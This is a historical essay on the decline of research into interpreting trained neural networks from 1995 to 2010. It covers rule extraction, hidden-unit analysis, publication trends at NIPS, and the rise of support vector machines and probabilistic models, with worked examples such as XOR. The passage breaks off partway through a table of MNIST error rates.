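# The Decline of Research on Interpreting Trained Neural Networks, 1995–2010

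## How and why trained networks were interpreted before the late 1990s

An artificial neural network is a program made of simple units that pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. A training procedure adjusts the weights on examples until the outputs come close to the right answers. Because nobody writes the rule that turns inputs into outputs, a network can do a task well while its designer has little idea how. Between about 1986 and 1997, many researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology and linguistics examined the inner workings of trained networks to find out what they had learned. Much of this work slowed in the following decade, and parts of it returned after 2009 in research on deep learning, the training of networks with many layers.

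### Units, weights and training

Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the weight on that connection, then adds up the results and a constant of its own, called the bias. It converts the total x into an output between 0 and 1, usually with the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Large negative totals give an output near 0, a total of zero gives 0.5, and large positive totals give an output near 1. A negative bias therefore acts as a threshold, because the output exceeds 0.5 only when the weighted inputs add up to more than the bias's absolute value.

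In a feedforward network, units are arranged in layers and activity passes one way, from input units that describe the case, through any layers in between, to output units that give the answer. A recurrent network has connections that loop back, so its response to the current input depends partly on its own earlier state. This memory suits it to sequences such as sentences. The network that Elman used for language in *Finding Structure in Time* (1990) copies its internal state after each word into "context units" and feeds the copy back in with the next word.

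Most of this work used networks trained by backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (*Nature*, 1986). The procedure runs an example forward through the network and calculates the error as half the sum of the squared differences between the actual and desired outputs. A backward pass then computes, layer by layer from the output down, how much a small change in each weight would change that error, and the procedure moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. Training changes only the weights and biases, not the wiring, so whatever the network has learned has to be in those numbers.

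This matters partly because hidden units have no meaning assigned in advance. The designer decides what the input and output units stand for, so that one input represents Colin, for example, and one output means "metal cylinder". Hidden units lie between the input and output units, and training determines how they respond. The task specifies what the outputs should be but not when a hidden unit should be active. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a book chapter published that year by the same three authors, notes that a network with no hidden units has no internal representation and must rely on the coding of its input.

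Networks without hidden units often perform worse than networks with them. In 1988 Gorman and Sejnowski trained networks to tell sonar echoes off a metal cylinder from echoes off a rock. According to *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, the description of the data that Scott Fahlman maintained, when the researchers divided the data at random, networks without hidden units classified 77.1 per cent of new echoes correctly, and networks with twelve hidden units 84.7 per cent. The researchers had not specified what those twelve units should respond to. Hidden-unit analysis is the study of a trained network's hidden weights or activations (the units' outputs), through inspection, clustering or similar methods, to find out what the units respond to.

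### Reading a unit as a rule

A sigmoid unit with three inputs, each either 0 or 1, might have weights of 4, 4 and 4 and a bias of −6. Its total starts at −6 and rises by 4 for each input that is on, so its output depends only on how many inputs are on. The output is about 0.002 with none on, 0.12 with one, 0.88 with two and 0.998 with all three. For most purposes, one can replace the weights and bias with the rule "on if at least two of the three inputs are on". This is an M-of-N rule, which holds when at least M of N listed conditions are true.

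Real units are less tidy, but they can sometimes be read the same way. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik worked through a unit with seven inputs and a threshold of 10.9. Three of its weights are close to 6.1 and the other four are close to 1.1. One strong input and all four weak ones add up to only 10.5, which is below the threshold, while two strong inputs alone reach 12.2. The weak inputs therefore never affect whether the unit activates, and it reduces to "2 of {A, C, F}", where the letters name the three strong inputs.

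Translating a unit into a rule this way works well only if the unit's inputs and output are close to 0 or 1. If the weights in the first example were 1, 1 and 1 and the bias −1.5, the 2-of-3 rule would still mark the point where the output crosses one half, but the outputs on either side would be 0.38 and 0.62, so the next layer would receive intermediate values instead of a clear yes or no. If all three inputs of the original unit are 0.5, as may happen when they come from other hidden units, the output is exactly 0.5, a case the rule does not cover. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, therefore assumed that every unit in a trained network is close to fully on or fully off. They found this to be true of their own networks, whose starting weights came from a set of written rules, but they had conceded in an earlier paper that networks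 without such a start violate the method's assumptions.

If a network is small enough, all of it can also be interpreted this way. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained one with six inputs, two hidden units and one output to detect whether a row of six 0s and 1s is symmetrical. Its weights and biases explain its output for all 64 possible inputs. In each hidden unit, the weights on mirror-image positions are equal in size and opposite in sign. The weighted inputs from a symmetrical row therefore sum to zero, so the negative biases keep both hidden units off, and the output unit's positive bias turns it on. The weights on each side of the midpoint are in the ratio 1:2:4, so each of the eight possible half-rows gives a different sum, which only its mirror image can cancel. The second hidden unit has the same weights with the signs reversed, so any asymmetrical row turns on one of the two,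 which turns the output off.

In their other, harder example, the network had to complete statements about two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. Given "Colin" and "has-aunt", for instance, it had to name his aunts. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so the input coding contained nothing about nationality or generation. Rumelhart and colleagues looked at the weights from those 24 units to a group of six hidden units and found that one hidden unit mainly separated English from Italian, another marked a person's generation, and a third marked the branch of the family. Each person was represented by a pattern over the six units, and each unit helped to code many people, so no single hidden unit stood for Colin. This distributed representation appears to have helped the network generalise, since it correctly completed the four statements, out of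 104, that it had not been trained on.

To make the weights easier to read, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams shrank every weight by 0.2 per cent after each change, so that only useful ones stayed large, but they gave a meaning for only three of the six units in the group and none for the central layer of twelve. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a history of methods for explaining networks, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) call the paper arguably the first study in mechanistic interpretability, the present-day name for reverse-engineering networks. They also credit it with labelling the rule in each neuron and weight, which is true of the symmetry network but overstated for the family-tree network.

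### Why researchers wanted to know

One practical motive for interpreting trained networks was that people ought to be able to learn why a program sorted patients or loan applicants as it did, and a list of weights doesn't explain this. Towell and Shavlik called the trained network a "black box" and argued that it is hard to be confident in a network that addresses a real-world problem if its decisions can't be understood. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, thought that networks might not reach their full potential without "some form of explanation capability". In an early medical example, Saito and Nakano published a diagnostic expert system (a program that reasons from explicit rules) based on a neural network in 1988. They obtained its rules from the trained network. According to Duch's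 *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, they kept the rules manageable by limiting the number of conditions and allowing only conditions that occurred in the training cases.

Other researchers were more interested in the data than in the network, since a network that classifies well may have picked up a regularity that experts have missed. Towell and Shavlik applied this idea to promoters, the stretches of DNA at which a cell begins to copy a gene. They started with a set of written rules that classified only half of the examples correctly, built the rules into a network, trained it, and extracted new rules. The new rules confirmed the importance of the positions named in the old ones but allowed imperfect matches, and a large part of the original set was gone. A competing program that revised the written rules directly, without a network, had dropped the same ones. Towell and Shavlik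 took this as evidence about the biology. It is good evidence that the deletions were not a quirk of their extraction method, but both programs started from the same rules and used similar examples, so a bias in the data would have affected both equally.

The third motive came from connectionism, the programme, strongest in the 1980s and 1990s, of modelling cognition with networks of simple units. Connectionists treated the inside of a trained network as a theory of cognition, or at least a candidate for one. Elman wanted to know whether a learner could pick up classes such as noun and verb from word order alone, which might seem to require considerable innate knowledge. He generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29 and trained a recurrent network to predict the next word. Each word was represented by an arbitrary code with a single 1 and the rest 0s, which contained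 no information about its meaning or grammar. After training, he froze the weights, ran the text through again, recorded the activations of the 150 hidden units at every word, and averaged them for each vocabulary word. A clustering program then grouped the words by the similarity of these averages. The clusters separated verbs from nouns, verbs that need an object from verbs that do not, animate nouns from inanimate ones, and humans from animals.

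The result is striking, but it needs two qualifications. Elman's sentence generator used exactly these classes to fill its templates, so the data contained the structure in a far cleaner form than real speech does. Elman also printed a warning from Tony Plate in a footnote. Words of one class tend to follow the same kinds of words, and a hidden activation depends heavily on what came before, so averaging each word's activations could make words of a class look alike even in a network that had learned nothing. The remedy is to cluster the individual occurrences of each word and check that they still group together.

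### The methods

Baron's survey, *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, describes a shift from studying domain-specific internal representations towards more general forms of knowledge, such as rules. The oldest tool was reading the weights by hand, as with the symmetry network. Sejnowski and Rosenberg suggested clustering hidden activations in 1987, in their work on NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. Elman later used this method, which replaces thousands of numbers with a tree of similarities. Pruning removes units or connections that contribute little, in the hope that what remains is simple enough to understand. Rule extraction produces symbolic rules, decision trees or automata that describe what a trained network does. Automaton extraction, the branch for recurrent networks, groups their hidden states into a small number of clusters and treats these as the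 states of a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads symbols. The idea followed naturally from *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, in which Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland trained a network on strings from a finite-state grammar. They found that it could become a perfect recogniser of that grammar, and saw that its clustered activations carried information about the whole path through the string.

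Pruning a network can make it easier to understand but less accurate. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky remarked that a network opened up for inspection looks like "a big pile of goo". They measured a unit's relevance by how much the error on the training examples would rise if the unit were removed. One of their test networks had four inputs and had to switch on when inputs A and B were both on or, as an exception, when all four were off. One hidden unit came to handle the rule and another the exception, with average relevance scores of 1.49 and 0.17. Removing the second unit would leave a network that can be described in one sentence and gets 15 of the 16 cases right. Mozer and Smolensky thought one might prefer such a network to a complex one that makes no mistakes.

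Decompositional methods of rule extraction work from individual units and weights. They find a rule for each hidden and output unit, as in the 2-of-3 example, and chain the rules together. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its outputs. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented a pedagogical program called TREPAN. It runs inputs through the network and uses the outputs to grow a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a classification. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, trace the distinction to the survey by Andrews and colleagues, which also had a class of "eclectic" methods. These examine the units but produce rules that relate inputs directly to outputs.

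A description extracted by any of these methods can be judged on fidelity and accuracy. Fidelity is how often the description gives the same answer as the network. Accuracy is how often the description, or the network itself, gives the correct answer on new cases. Suppose a network that answers yes or no gets 90 of 100 new cases right, and the extracted rules agree with it on 95. The rules could be right on as few as 85 cases, if the network was right on all five where they disagree, or as many as 95, if it was wrong on all five. In their promoter work, Towell and Shavlik found that the rules did at least as well on new cases as the networks they came from, and they suspected that extraction had removed details the networks had memorised. This is good for a biologist, but less so for someone who wants to know why the network itself gave an answer, because rules that are more accurate than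 a network must disagree with it on some cases.

All of these networks were tiny by later standards. The symmetry detector had two hidden units, the family-tree network 30, and the largest sonar network 24. One of the networks that Mozer and Smolensky pruned had seven inputs, one hidden unit and one output. Towell and Shavlik's promoter network had about 3,000 connections, which their method reduced to nine rules that they called "somewhat murky". Elman's network, with 31 inputs, 31 outputs and 150 hidden units, had around 32,000 adjustable weights, assuming its layers were fully connected. That was too many to read by hand, and Elman clustered the network's activations instead.

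## What declined, when, and by how much

Neural network research as a whole, rule extraction and hidden-unit analysis followed different courses after the mid-1990s, so no single date of decline fits all three. Neural networks lost standing at the leading machine-learning conferences from about 1998, though probably not in science at large. Rule extraction disappeared from those conferences a little earlier, but researchers elsewhere kept inventing methods at a steady rate until about 2002, after which new ones became scarce. There is no usable count for hidden-unit analysis, and the little indirect evidence does not show a collapse.

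### Neural networks as a whole

In 2000 the organisers of Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, now NeurIPS), an annual conference on machine learning and neuroscience, pointed out that the term "neural networks" in a submitted paper's title was negatively correlated with acceptance. The correlation was positive for support vector machines, which classify a new case by its similarity to stored training cases, and for two tools of probabilistic modelling, Bayesian networks and variational methods. This account comes from *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003).

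The evidence is second-hand. Simard and colleagues at Microsoft reported the organisers' remark in two sentences of a paper on handwriting recognition, without giving a source, the size of the correlations or the number of papers behind them. The remark covers one conference in one year. A negative correlation also doesn't show how many network papers there were, only that a smaller proportion of them got in. That could be because reviewers had grown tired of the subject, or because weaker submissions were more likely to use the older term. Simard and colleagues were also making a case for giving networks another look. Their best network misread 0.4 per cent of the handwritten digits in a standard test, the lowest error they knew of.

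The remark also concerns titles, and papers on interpretation often left "neural networks" out of theirs. Between 1991 and 1995 the NIPS proceedings carried at least six papers on extracting rules or decision trees from networks. Only two had the term in the title, one by Towell and Shavlik in 1991 and one by Sebastian Thrun in 1994. The correlation therefore cannot show how reviewers treated this kind of work in 2000.

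Simard and colleagues also gave their impression that networks had been extremely popular in the early 1990s but had fallen out of favour in the previous five years, which puts the turn at about 1998. NIPS was growing at the time, with submissions up by nearly 30 per cent in a year (NIPS, 2001), so network papers could have become a smaller share of the conference without becoming fewer.

For *Neurons Spike Back* (2018), Cardon, Cointet and Mazières searched Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications, in February 2018 for two sets of terms. The "connectionist" set, which included "artificial neural network", "perceptron", "backprop" and "deep learning", returned 106,278 publications. The "symbolic" set, which included "expert system", "logic programming" and "theorem prover", returned 65,522. They then compared the number of publications cited by each group, period by period, from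 1935 to 2005. Symbolic work, in which programs reason with explicit symbols and rules, pulled ahead in the early 1960s, and connectionist work became clearly dominant in the mid-1990s.

Yet the same article describes 1995 to 2007 as a winter for neural networks, with little institutional support and conferences refusing papers. The two claims are compatible because the chart compares neural networks with symbolic AI, not with other machine learning methods. Neither set of search terms includes support vector machines or Bayesian networks, so the chart would not show neural networks losing ground to them. If research on expert systems declined, the ratio would rise even if research on neural networks did not grow. Cardon and colleagues adjusted both numbers for the total number of publications in Web of Science, but dividing the top and bottom of a ratio by the same total does not change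 the ratio.

The date of the search may also distort the chart. A corpus collected in 2018 contains many recent articles on deep learning, and these cite older work on networks. The captions don't make clear whether the chart places each cited publication in the year it appeared. If it does, a 1997 paper that few people read at the time may be included because articles from 2015 cited it. The later revival could then explain part of the dominance that begins in the mid-1990s.

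The evidence for the winter is mostly testimony. Cardon and colleagues interviewed three French computer scientists who took part in the revival of networks. One, who works on computer vision, remembered that until 2010 a paper on a neural network could not get published. The paper by Simard and colleagues shows that this is an exaggeration, and people who ended up on the winning side have some reason to remember the opposition as total. Cardon and colleagues also report that in 2007, when NIPS refused their papers, network researchers held their own meeting at a nearby hotel. Together with the title correlation, this makes a fair case that networks lost favour at the conferences where machine-learning researchers most wanted to publish, but it does not show that fewer people were using them. An engineer who fitted a small network to factory measurements would count as connectionist in Web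 of Science, whatever NIPS reviewers thought of the method.

### Counting rule extraction

Rule extraction is better documented. El Mekkaoui and colleagues searched the main academic databases and seven earlier surveys for papers that present a method of extracting rules from feedforward networks, and kept 89, the earliest from 1988. They describe a large number of papers in the 1990s and a decline afterwards, "possibly due to reduced interest in neural networks". The table below groups by date the 88 papers that can be identified from their method tables and discussion. The third column leaves out papers on a method that the same researchers had already published.

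| Years | Papers | Papers with a new method | Papers in NIPS proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1992 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| 1993–1997 | 24 | 16 | 4 |
| 1998–2002 | 18 | 17 | 0 |
| 2003–2007 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| 2008–2012 | 8 | 7 | 0 |

The total number of papers began to fall after 1997, but this first drop came from fewer repeat publications of the same method. In the busiest period, researchers often published one method several times. Three papers describe NeuroRule, a program for extracting rules from pruned networks, and three more describe the M-of-N method. Counting each method once, 17 new methods appeared in the five years after 1997, compared with 16 in the five years before. The lasting decline began after 2001. From 1995 to 2001, three to five papers appeared each year, but there were only two in 2002 and none in 2003, 2005 or 2007. The rate of new methods fell by about two-thirds and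 had not recovered by 2012.

This timing explains why several leading specialists in rule extraction could still write, in a chapter published in 2000, that active research had continued unabated for almost ten years. They had an interest in saying so, but the count supports their claim. Their reference list includes papers due to appear in 1999, so they were probably writing that year, when new methods were appearing as fast as ever. If a general loss of interest in neural networks caused the later decline, it took several years to affect this field.

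The numbers are small enough that a few people can change them noticeably. Rudy Setiono wrote or co-wrote eleven of the 88 papers, including two of the seven from 2003 to 2007. The list is also incomplete, omitting Towell and Shavlik's 1991 NIPS paper, for instance. El Mekkaoui and colleagues filled gaps from earlier surveys, three of which date from 1995 to 1998, so papers from the early and middle 1990s had more chances of being noticed than later ones.

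The table's scope is a more important limitation. It excludes recurrent networks, fuzzy rules (rules with graded conditions such as "temperature is high") and papers that only apply an existing method. A field that has settled on its methods may produce fewer new ones and use the existing ones more, so counting only new methods can overstate a decline in activity. The table omits three papers published in *Neural Computation* in 2005 and 2006 that cite the 1995 survey by Andrews and colleagues: Henrik Jacobsson's review of rule extraction from recurrent networks, his paper on a new extraction program, and Martin Holena's study of piecewise-linear networks. Papers of the same kinds from the 1990s are missing too, so there is no reason to think that a wider search would remove the decline, though it might make it smaller.

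### Leaving the machine-learning conferences

The last column of the table shows that where papers were published changed before their number fell. Of the 33 listed papers from 1988 to 1997, five appeared at NIPS and two at the International Conference on Machine Learning. None of the 33 from 1998 to 2012 appeared at either. Nine of these later papers appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks* or at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks, which both served people already working on networks. Others appeared in *Expert Systems with Applications*, the *European Journal of Operational Research* and the journal of Japan's operations research society. The field also had its own special issues of journals. *Neural Networks and Structured Knowledge*, by Kurfess, introduced the second part of one, which covered rule extraction and applications.

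One branch of the field seems to have stopped while another carried on, with little sign that researchers moved from NIPS to these journals. The five NIPS papers on the list had eight authors, among them Craven, Shavlik, Mozer, Smolensky and Thrun, and none of the eight has a later paper on the list, though Alexander and Mozer did return to their method in the journal *Neural Networks* in 1999. Engineering conferences had carried rule extraction from the start, since Saito and Nakano presented their medical system at one in 1988. It is unclear from the list whether NIPS turned such papers down or nobody sent any.

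NIPS also held workshops, which were informal meetings after the main programme whose topics depended on who volunteered to organise them. In 1996 one was devoted to rule extraction from trained networks and had printed proceedings. A British artificial-intelligence society held another on the subject that year at the University of Sussex. Four years later, *Post-NIPS 2000 Workshops* (Caruana and de Sa, 2000) listed 18 workshops, none of them on rule extraction or on understanding trained networks. One was on kernel-based learning, the family of methods that includes support vector machines, and another was on software for Bayesian analysis.

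*NIPS 2001 workshops* (Zemel, 2001) listed 19 workshops for December 2001, including one on artificial neural networks in safety-related areas. Rule extraction would have been a natural topic there, since safety engineers can use an account of what a network will do. NIPS (2001) later listed the workshop as cancelled. This is weak evidence of decline, because NIPS cancelled three others at the same time, on quantum neural computing, preference elicitation and knowledge representation in meta-learning, and gave no reason for any of them. Interest in safety-related networks had not vanished either, since Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published a report on their industrial uses in the same year. The absence of rule extraction from the whole 2000 programme, four years after it had a workshop of its own, is more informative.

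### Why hidden-unit analysis resists counting

No comparable list exists for hidden-unit analysis, and compiling one would be difficult. Researchers who extract rules usually say so in the title, but those who analyzed hidden units often did so in a few paragraphs of a paper about something else. Elman's clustering of words appeared in *Finding Structure in Time*, and the family-tree analysis appeared in a paper that introduced a training procedure. Searching for the phrase would not help much, because almost anyone who trains a network states how many hidden units it has.

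A search of titles would miss the small piece of hidden-unit analysis in the handwriting paper that Simard and colleagues published in 2003, in the middle of the supposed winter. Their network had one layer of 100 hidden units, and they varied that number to control how closely the network could fit the data. They also remark, in half a sentence, that after training the first-layer units look like detectors of edges, ink and intersections. This doesn't tell us much about the general practice, because we can't know how many other engineers made similar remarks or left them out.

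The list of rule-extraction papers offers a partial check on whether researchers lost interest in the inside of networks. If they had, the share of pedagogical methods, which ignore a network's internals, should have risen, but it rose only slightly through 2012. Of the 33 papers from 1988 to 1997, 29 include at least one method that uses the internals, compared with 26 of the 33 from 1998 to 2012 and 11 of the 22 from 2016 to 2021. Researchers who still extracted rules during the decline were therefore mostly still using the internals. However, these papers are a small, self-selected group, and turning units into rules is a narrower activity than asking what the units represent.

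Much of the rest of hidden-unit analysis was done in psychology and linguistics, so NIPS and the engineering journals are a poor guide to whether it continued. One of the 18 NIPS workshops in 2000 was on computational neuropsychology, which uses network models to infer how the normal mind is organised from the behaviour of patients with brain damage. Its organisers were Sara Solla, Martha Farah and Michael Mozer, the last of whom had earlier pruned networks with Smolensky. They wrote that work in their field had had "relatively little contact" with the NIPS community and that they wanted to bring the two together.

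## How kernel methods and probabilistic models displaced hidden units

In 2000, reviewers at NIPS favoured kernel methods and probabilistic models. A support vector machine, the best-known kernel method, learns no hidden units. A probabilistic model has internal variables, but its designer usually names them before seeing any data. Researchers who moved to either kind of model had little use for techniques for working out what hidden units represented.

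### The support vector machine's decision function

Suppose each training case is a list of numbers xᵢ with a label yᵢ of +1 or −1. A linear classifier calculates w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, one per input, and b is a constant, and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign. The dot product w·x multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. The classifier's boundary is flat, and usually many flat boundaries separate the same training cases. The support vector machine picks the one with the widest gap, or margin, between the two classes. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) extended the method to data that no flat boundary separates perfectly.

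Multiplying w and b by the same positive number does not move the boundary, so one can fix their scale by requiring yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) to be at least 1 for every training case and exactly 1 for the nearest ones. The margin is then 2/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so the widest margin comes from the smallest w. To minimise ½‖w‖² under these conditions, the standard method gives each training case a number αᵢ, which cannot be negative, and subtracts αᵢ[yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − 1] from the quantity being minimised. At the solution, the derivatives with respect to w and b are zero, which gives:

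w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0

The weights are therefore a sum of training cases. Putting this w back into the classifier gives the sign of Σ αᵢyᵢ(xᵢ·x) + b, where the training cases appear only in dot products with the new case. The same is true of the calculation that finds the αs. One can therefore replace every dot product with a kernel K, a function equal to the dot product of two cases after some fixed transformation of both:

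f(x) = sign(Σ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b)

K(xᵢ, x) measures how similar the new case x is to the stored case xᵢ. The label yᵢ determines whether that similarity counts towards +1 or −1, αᵢ determines how much it counts, and b shifts the total. Training cases that lie beyond the margin on the correct side have an α of zero, so they drop out of the sum. The remaining cases are the support vectors.

A network's hidden layer also transforms the input before a final weighted sum, so Cortes and Vapnik drew their machine as a two-layer network. Training shapes a network's transformation, but they describe the kernel's as a "non-linear mapping chosen a priori". Nothing in their machine corresponds to the unit that learned to separate English from Italian people in the family-tree network. An interpreter can look at the support vectors instead. On a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, Cortes and Vapnik needed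 between 989 and 2,765 of them for each of the ten digits. Each is a picture that is easy to look at, and together they show which cases lie close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it, but not which features of the pictures matter.

### XOR worked twice

In the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. With +1 for on and −1 for off, the answer is yes for (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and no for (1, 1) and (−1, −1). No straight line separates the yes cases from the no cases.

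A network with two sigmoid hidden units can solve XOR. Both hidden units have weights of 4 and 4, but one has a bias of 4 and the other a bias of −4. The unit with the positive bias is on when at least one input is on (OR), and the other is on only when both are (AND). The output unit has a weight of 10 from the OR unit, −10 from the AND unit and a bias of −5, so it is on only when exactly one input is on.

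| Inputs | OR unit | AND unit | Network output | −x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.99 | +1 |
| (1, −1) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.99 | +1 |
| (1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.01 | −1 |

Someone who did not know how the network worked could recover "one or the other, but not both" from its weights.

The last column comes from a support vector machine with the kernel K(x, z) = (1 + x·z)². Comparing any of the four cases with itself gives 9, because x·x is 2. Comparing two different cases gives 1, because their dot product is either 0 or −2. The problem is symmetrical, so all four cases should have the same α. For a yes case, the sum is then 9α from the case itself, plus α from the other yes case, minus α from each of the two no cases, which makes 8α. For a no case it is −8α. These totals plus b must equal +1 and −1, so every α is 1/8 and b is 0.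 The sum inside the sign function is:

⅛[(1 + x₁ − x₂)² + (1 − x₁ + x₂)² − (1 + x₁ + x₂)² − (1 − x₁ − x₂)²] = −x₁x₂

All the other terms cancel. Chiarandini's *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2013), a set of university exercises, gives the same boundary, x₁x₂ = 0. Meila's *Support Vector Machines and Kernel Machines* (2023) gets it from just three features, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂, with the labels reversed.

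The formula −x₁x₂ is easy to read, arguably easier than the network, since it is positive exactly when the inputs have opposite signs. But the kernel contained the product x₁x₂ from the start, along with every other term up to degree 2, and training only set the weight of each term, so the machine did not develop any intermediate concept. The formula also quickly becomes unreadable as problems grow. For images of 256 pixels, a kernel of degree 4 covers more than 180 million terms.

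### One solution or many

Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. Burges, in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, discusses when such a solution is also unique. Training a neural network does not guarantee the best solution, because the error can have many separate low points, and the starting weights determine which one training reaches.

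A network can solve XOR about as well with hidden units that compute something other than OR and AND. One hidden unit can have weights of 4 and −4 and a bias of −4, so it turns on only for (1, −1). The other can have weights of −4 and 4 with the same bias, so it turns on only for (−1, 1). The output unit then turns on if either hidden unit is on. One researcher might report that a network had learned OR and AND, and another might report that theirs had learned "only the first" and "only the second". Both would be right about their own networks, but neither description would follow from the data alone. By contrast, two people who train a support vector machine on the same data with the same kernel and settings get the same decision function.

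Cortes and Vapnik note that a support vector machine's decision function is unique, but its expression in terms of support vectors may not be. Suppose the training cases are the four corners of a square, with the two right-hand corners labelled +1 and the two left-hand corners −1. The boundary is the vertical line through the middle. One solution gives all four corners a weight (α) of 0.25, and another gives the top two 0.5 and the bottom two 0. If we take the support vectors as the cases that explain the decision, the same function has two different explanations.

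Convexity also became an argument in the dispute over networks. A pioneer of deep learning in France told Cardon and colleagues that supporters of support vector machines answered paper after paper by complaining that networks were not convex. In 2007 Yann LeCun, who had developed convolutional networks for reading digits, joked that the field had caught "convexitis". Both accounts come from the neural network side, which eventually won, but the complaint was accurate. It concerned whether training would find the best solution, not whether anyone could explain the result. Cardon and colleagues describe the later return to networks as a sacrifice of intelligibility to handle complex data. That is fair for the mathematics of training, which is much better understood for support vector machines, but less fair for the trained model, since most people could not use 2,765 support vectors as an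 explanation.

### Networks with infinitely many hidden units

Radford Neal showed in the mid-1990s that a very wide network can itself turn into a kernel method. Take a network with H hidden units whose output is v₁h₁(x) + … + v_Hh_H(x), where hⱼ(x) is the activation of hidden unit j for input x and vⱼ is its weight to the output. Before training, draw the incoming weights of every hidden unit at random from the same distribution, and draw each vⱼ independently with a mean of zero and a variance of s²/H. The output for any input is then a sum of H small, independent random terms. As H grows, the central limit theorem makes the sum approach a normal (Gaussian) distribution, and the outputs for any finite set of inputs approach a joint normal distribution. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process. The covariance of its outputs for two inputs x and z, a measure of how closely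 they tend to move together, is:

K(x, z) = s² × the average of h(x)h(z) over randomly drawn hidden units

With suitable priors on its weights, a Bayesian neural network becomes a Gaussian process as its number of hidden units goes to infinity, and the covariance function of that process is a kernel K. If the noise in the training data is normally distributed, the average prediction for a new case x is a weighted sum of its similarities K(xᵢ, x) to the training cases. A support vector machine classifies by taking the sign of the same kind of sum. The kernel can be calculated without building any hidden units because it depends only on an average over them.

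The result also suggests that there would be little to find in individual hidden units. In a network with H hidden units, each contributes on average 1/H of the output's variance, or 1 per cent with 100 units and 0.01 per cent with 10,000. As the number of units approaches infinity, the data still change the function the network computes, but the probability distribution over the weights into any single hidden unit stays the same as before training.

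In the late 1990s David MacKay, a physicist who had worked on Bayesian training of networks, asked how a method for smoothing data could replace models that were supposed to discover features, and whether researchers had thrown away something valuable. They probably lost little on tasks that need only sensible interpolation between known cases. The family-tree network is a clear example of what they could lose. It had a separate input unit for each person, so a kernel based on dot products would treat any two different people as equally similar, whatever their nationality or generation. The network had to learn which people were similar, and its hidden units provide evidence that it did.

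Neal's limit does not show that the hidden units of ordinary networks were meaningless, because it describes infinitely wide networks and the ones researchers examined were small. The limit also concerns a probability-weighted average over all possible sets of weights, whereas backpropagation searches for one good set. Neal also pointed out that if the output weights are drawn from a distribution with very heavy tails, a few hidden units keep large weights however wide the network becomes, and those units could still represent features.

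### Variables with names

Probabilistic models seemed to avoid the problem of interpretation altogether. *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines* (Diederich, 2008) lists conditional probabilities among the kinds of explanation that people accept, with a marathon as its example. Muscle pain is very likely after a marathon, so a marathon can explain the pain, but someone in pain may not have run one. A probabilistic model can calculate the probability in either direction. Suppose that 1 per cent of people ran a marathon yesterday, and that 90 per cent of them are sore today, as are 10 per cent of everyone else. Bayes' rule then gives a sore person a chance of 0.009/(0.009 + 0.099), or about 8 per cent, of having run one. A reader can check or dispute every number, and nobody has to work out what the variable "marathon" stands for. Some of the cognitive scientists who turned to Bayesian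 models valued the same quality.

The name a designer gives a variable is reliable only if the data tie the variable to what it names. Suppose the records cover soreness and tiredness but not who ran a marathon. A training procedure can still estimate a yes-or-no variable that accounts for the two symptoms, and the designer can label it "marathon". But the variable may instead mark people with influenza, who are also sore and tired. To find out, someone would have to look at which cases switch it on, as Elman did with his hidden units. Mixture models sort cases into a chosen number of groups, and the groups come without names. Boltzmann machines, which Hinton and Sejnowski developed in the 1980s, are both probabilistic models and neural networks, and training determines what their hidden units respond to.

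Naming the variables also does not make a large model easy to follow. A yes-or-no variable with 20 yes-or-no causes needs 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, probabilities if the designer makes no simplifying assumptions. A reader could understand each probability but could not predict what the whole model would do.

### Were networks less accurate?

Researchers might have dropped networks simply because the new methods made fewer mistakes, and some evidence from the mid-1990s supports this. Cortes and Vapnik trained support vector machines on 7,300 digits from the US Postal Service and tested them on 2,000 more. With kernels of degree 2 to 7, the error was between 4.2 and 4.7 per cent, compared with 6.6 per cent for the best two-layer network and 5.1 per cent for LeNet1, a five-layer network designed for the task. The best support vector machine misclassified 18 fewer digits than LeNet1, and some of that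 difference may be due to preprocessing, since Cortes and Vapnik centred, straightened and smoothed the images first. But their method needed no specially designed architecture, and it trained faster than LeNet1.

The 2003 paper by Simard and colleagues has a broader comparison on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Most of its results involve distorted copies of the training images, which teach a model that a slightly slanted 7 is still a 7. Affine distortions shift, rotate, stretch or skew the whole image. Elastic distortions, which the paper introduced, move nearby pixels together in random directions to imitate an unsteady hand. The table below groups the results by distortion.

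| Distortions added | Model | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| None | Two-layer network (2003) | 1.6% |
| Affine | Two-layer network (1998) | 1.6% |
| Affine | Support vector machine | 1.4% |
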